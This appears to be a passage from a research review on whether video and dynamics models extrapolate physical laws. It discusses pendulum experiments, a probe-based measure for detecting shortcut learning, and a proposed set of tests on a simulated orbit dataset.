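Later work makes copying look less inevitable. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six video models that other groups had trained on large collections of video. They trained small additions to each model on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake. The models were given the ceiling's motion and had to generate the lamp's motion.

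The lamps used in training had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 meters, and the test objects had lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 meters. Length determines how fast a pendulum swings, so the researchers could calculate which length best fit each generated video. If the models had copied the nearest training case, the calculated lengths would have been 0.81 and 1.51 meters. For three of the models, the calculated lengths always fell outside the training range in the correct direction. The most accurate model, Wan, had a median length error of at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were off by 14% to 17%.

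This is a small extrapolation. The time a pendulum takes to swing depends on the square root of its length, so the new swings were only 7% or 8% faster or slower than any in training.

It is also uncertain how new these conditions were, because the original training videos may have included swinging lamps. However, none of the six models could generate a normal swing before the extra training. Kang and colleagues had trained from scratch to avoid this uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained two smaller networks without the pretrained video generator. These had about half of Wan's error on ordinary validation cases but extrapolated less well. Their calculated lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan.

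The study also provides a clear case of failure on an unfamiliar input. A real pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

$$T \approx T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the largest angle, in radians, and $T_n$ is the time for a very small swing. With the smaller terms that this formula leaves out, a swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees. When Li and colleagues gave the model Hunyuan a single image of a lamp held at 60 degrees, the lamp stayed frozen in the air. When they gave it two seconds of earlier motion ending in the same position, the lamp swung, and wider swings took longer, as they should. Someone who had tried only the single image would have concluded that the model knew nothing about gravity.

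Errors also built up because each two-second piece of video started from the model's own previous output. Replacing that output with the true frames removed 61% to 76% of the later error in horizontal position.

A large error doesn't always mean the form of the law is wrong. In a version of Wan trained on three physical systems, removing some of the added weights made the lamp's error 4.5 times as large. The lamp still resonated, moved along a circular arc and swung more slowly at wide angles. Most of the extra error came from an effective length that was 10% too short.

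*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, points to a similar difficulty with state. Models generally scored lower on scenes where the outcome of one law set the starting conditions for another than on scenes with a single law. They also did worse on real footage than on simulations of the same laws.

### Causal use and out-of-distribution accuracy

If researchers could tell from a network's activations whether it will extrapolate, they wouldn't have to test it in every new condition. Liao and Cao claim to have found a way to tell. They compared twelve models on a task with a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in training but not elsewhere. A linear probe decoded the relevant conserved quantity from all twelve with an $R^2$ of 1.00, so decodability couldn't distinguish them.

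Their interchange test distinguished the models that relied on the shortcut from the robust ones. They took the score $\tau$ for an output trained on the conserved quantity and subtracted the score for the next-state output. The difference was about $-0.13$ for the six shortcut models, which had an out-of-distribution accuracy of 0.14, and $+0.66$ for the six robust models, which had an accuracy of 1.00. Across all twelve models, the correlation between this difference and accuracy was 0.97.

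The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is in effect one comparison between two kinds of model. The twelve models form two groups, and when two groups are far apart on both measures, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the measures are unrelated within each group. Liao and Cao don't say which physical system the task used, and they acknowledge that they haven't tried the measure on a large model's actual task.

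The measure could also penalize the behavior it is supposed to detect. It subtracts the score for the network's own next-state prediction, and a network that used energy to make that prediction would have a high score for it, so the difference would be smaller.

The finding fits the idea that a network extrapolates better when its output depends on the right quantity. A stronger test would use networks that rely on the shortcut to many different degrees and check whether the measure predicts each network's accuracy before that accuracy is known.

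### A test for one orbit dataset

A simulation of a light planet moving among fixed stars could test whether a network has learned a law or only interpolates. The network receives the planet's recent positions and each star's position and $GM$, all as ordinary numbers, and predicts the planet's next position after a time step of 0.1. In training, the planet stays between 1 and 4 units from every star.

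The training set should include some systems with one star and some with two. If every system had two stars, adding the stars' pulls would give the same force as doubling their average, so a network could fit the data with either rule. For four stars, doubling the average gives half the true force.

Before testing, the researcher fits several rival predictors to the same data. One looks up the most similar training case, and another fits a curve for the force and extends it in a straight line. A third fits ellipses when there is one star and looks up similar cases when there are two. A test condition is useful only if the rivals' predictions differ from Newton's by much more than the network's usual error.

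This rules out some tests that look demanding. At 8 units from a star with $GM=1$, gravity shifts the planet by only 0.00016 units per step, so even a network that predicted no force would seem to extrapolate well. At 0.5 units, the shift is about 0.04. The straight-line rival would predict a force of 2 there instead of 4, which puts the planet about 0.02 units from its true position after one step. Testing closer to the star is therefore much more informative than testing farther away.

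The researcher then runs four tests without further training:

1. **Closer approaches.** The planet comes within 0.5 units of a star. This tests whether the force continues to grow as the law requires.
2. **More stars.** The system has three or four stars, at distances that are familiar from training. The rivals that look up similar cases or fit ellipses should fail.
3. **Longer forecasts.** The network forecasts thousands of steps from its own predictions, then repeats the task with the true recent positions restored at every step. If the errors stay small in the second run, the failure in the first came from accumulated error.
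4. **A changed law.** The simulator uses a $1/r^3$ force. At 2 units from a star with $GM=1$, the true pull is now 0.125, but a network with Newton's law in its weights should still predict 0.25. If it predicts 0.125, it is taking the force from the recent path.

These tests should score the network's own predictions, unlike the out-of-distribution sets for PhyIP, which scored a probe.

The model's predictions should also be consistent with one another. *OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) tests this by having a video model predict what happens when someone pushes the same cube in different ways. The researchers then looked for physical properties that would explain the videos, first fitting each video separately and then fitting one set of properties to all of them. The fitting error rose from 0.075 to 0.098 when the videos had to share the same properties, so videos that looked plausible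 individually implied different physical properties.

For the planet, the researcher can fit a force of the form $k\,GM/r^n$ to the network's predictions. If the network has learned Newton's law, the first two tests should give $k=1$ and $n=2$, and one fit to both should be nearly as good as two separate ones. If it has learned the straight-line rival, $n$ should be about 1 between distances 1 and 0.5, because the rival's force only doubles there.

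The researcher should set the passing scores in advance and repeat the training from several random starting points. If a network passed the first two tests and made the expected error in the fourth, its results would be hard to explain as interpolation. It could still have learned a force that matches Newton's up to 4 units from a star but fades too quickly beyond that, so the results would support the law only over the distances tested.
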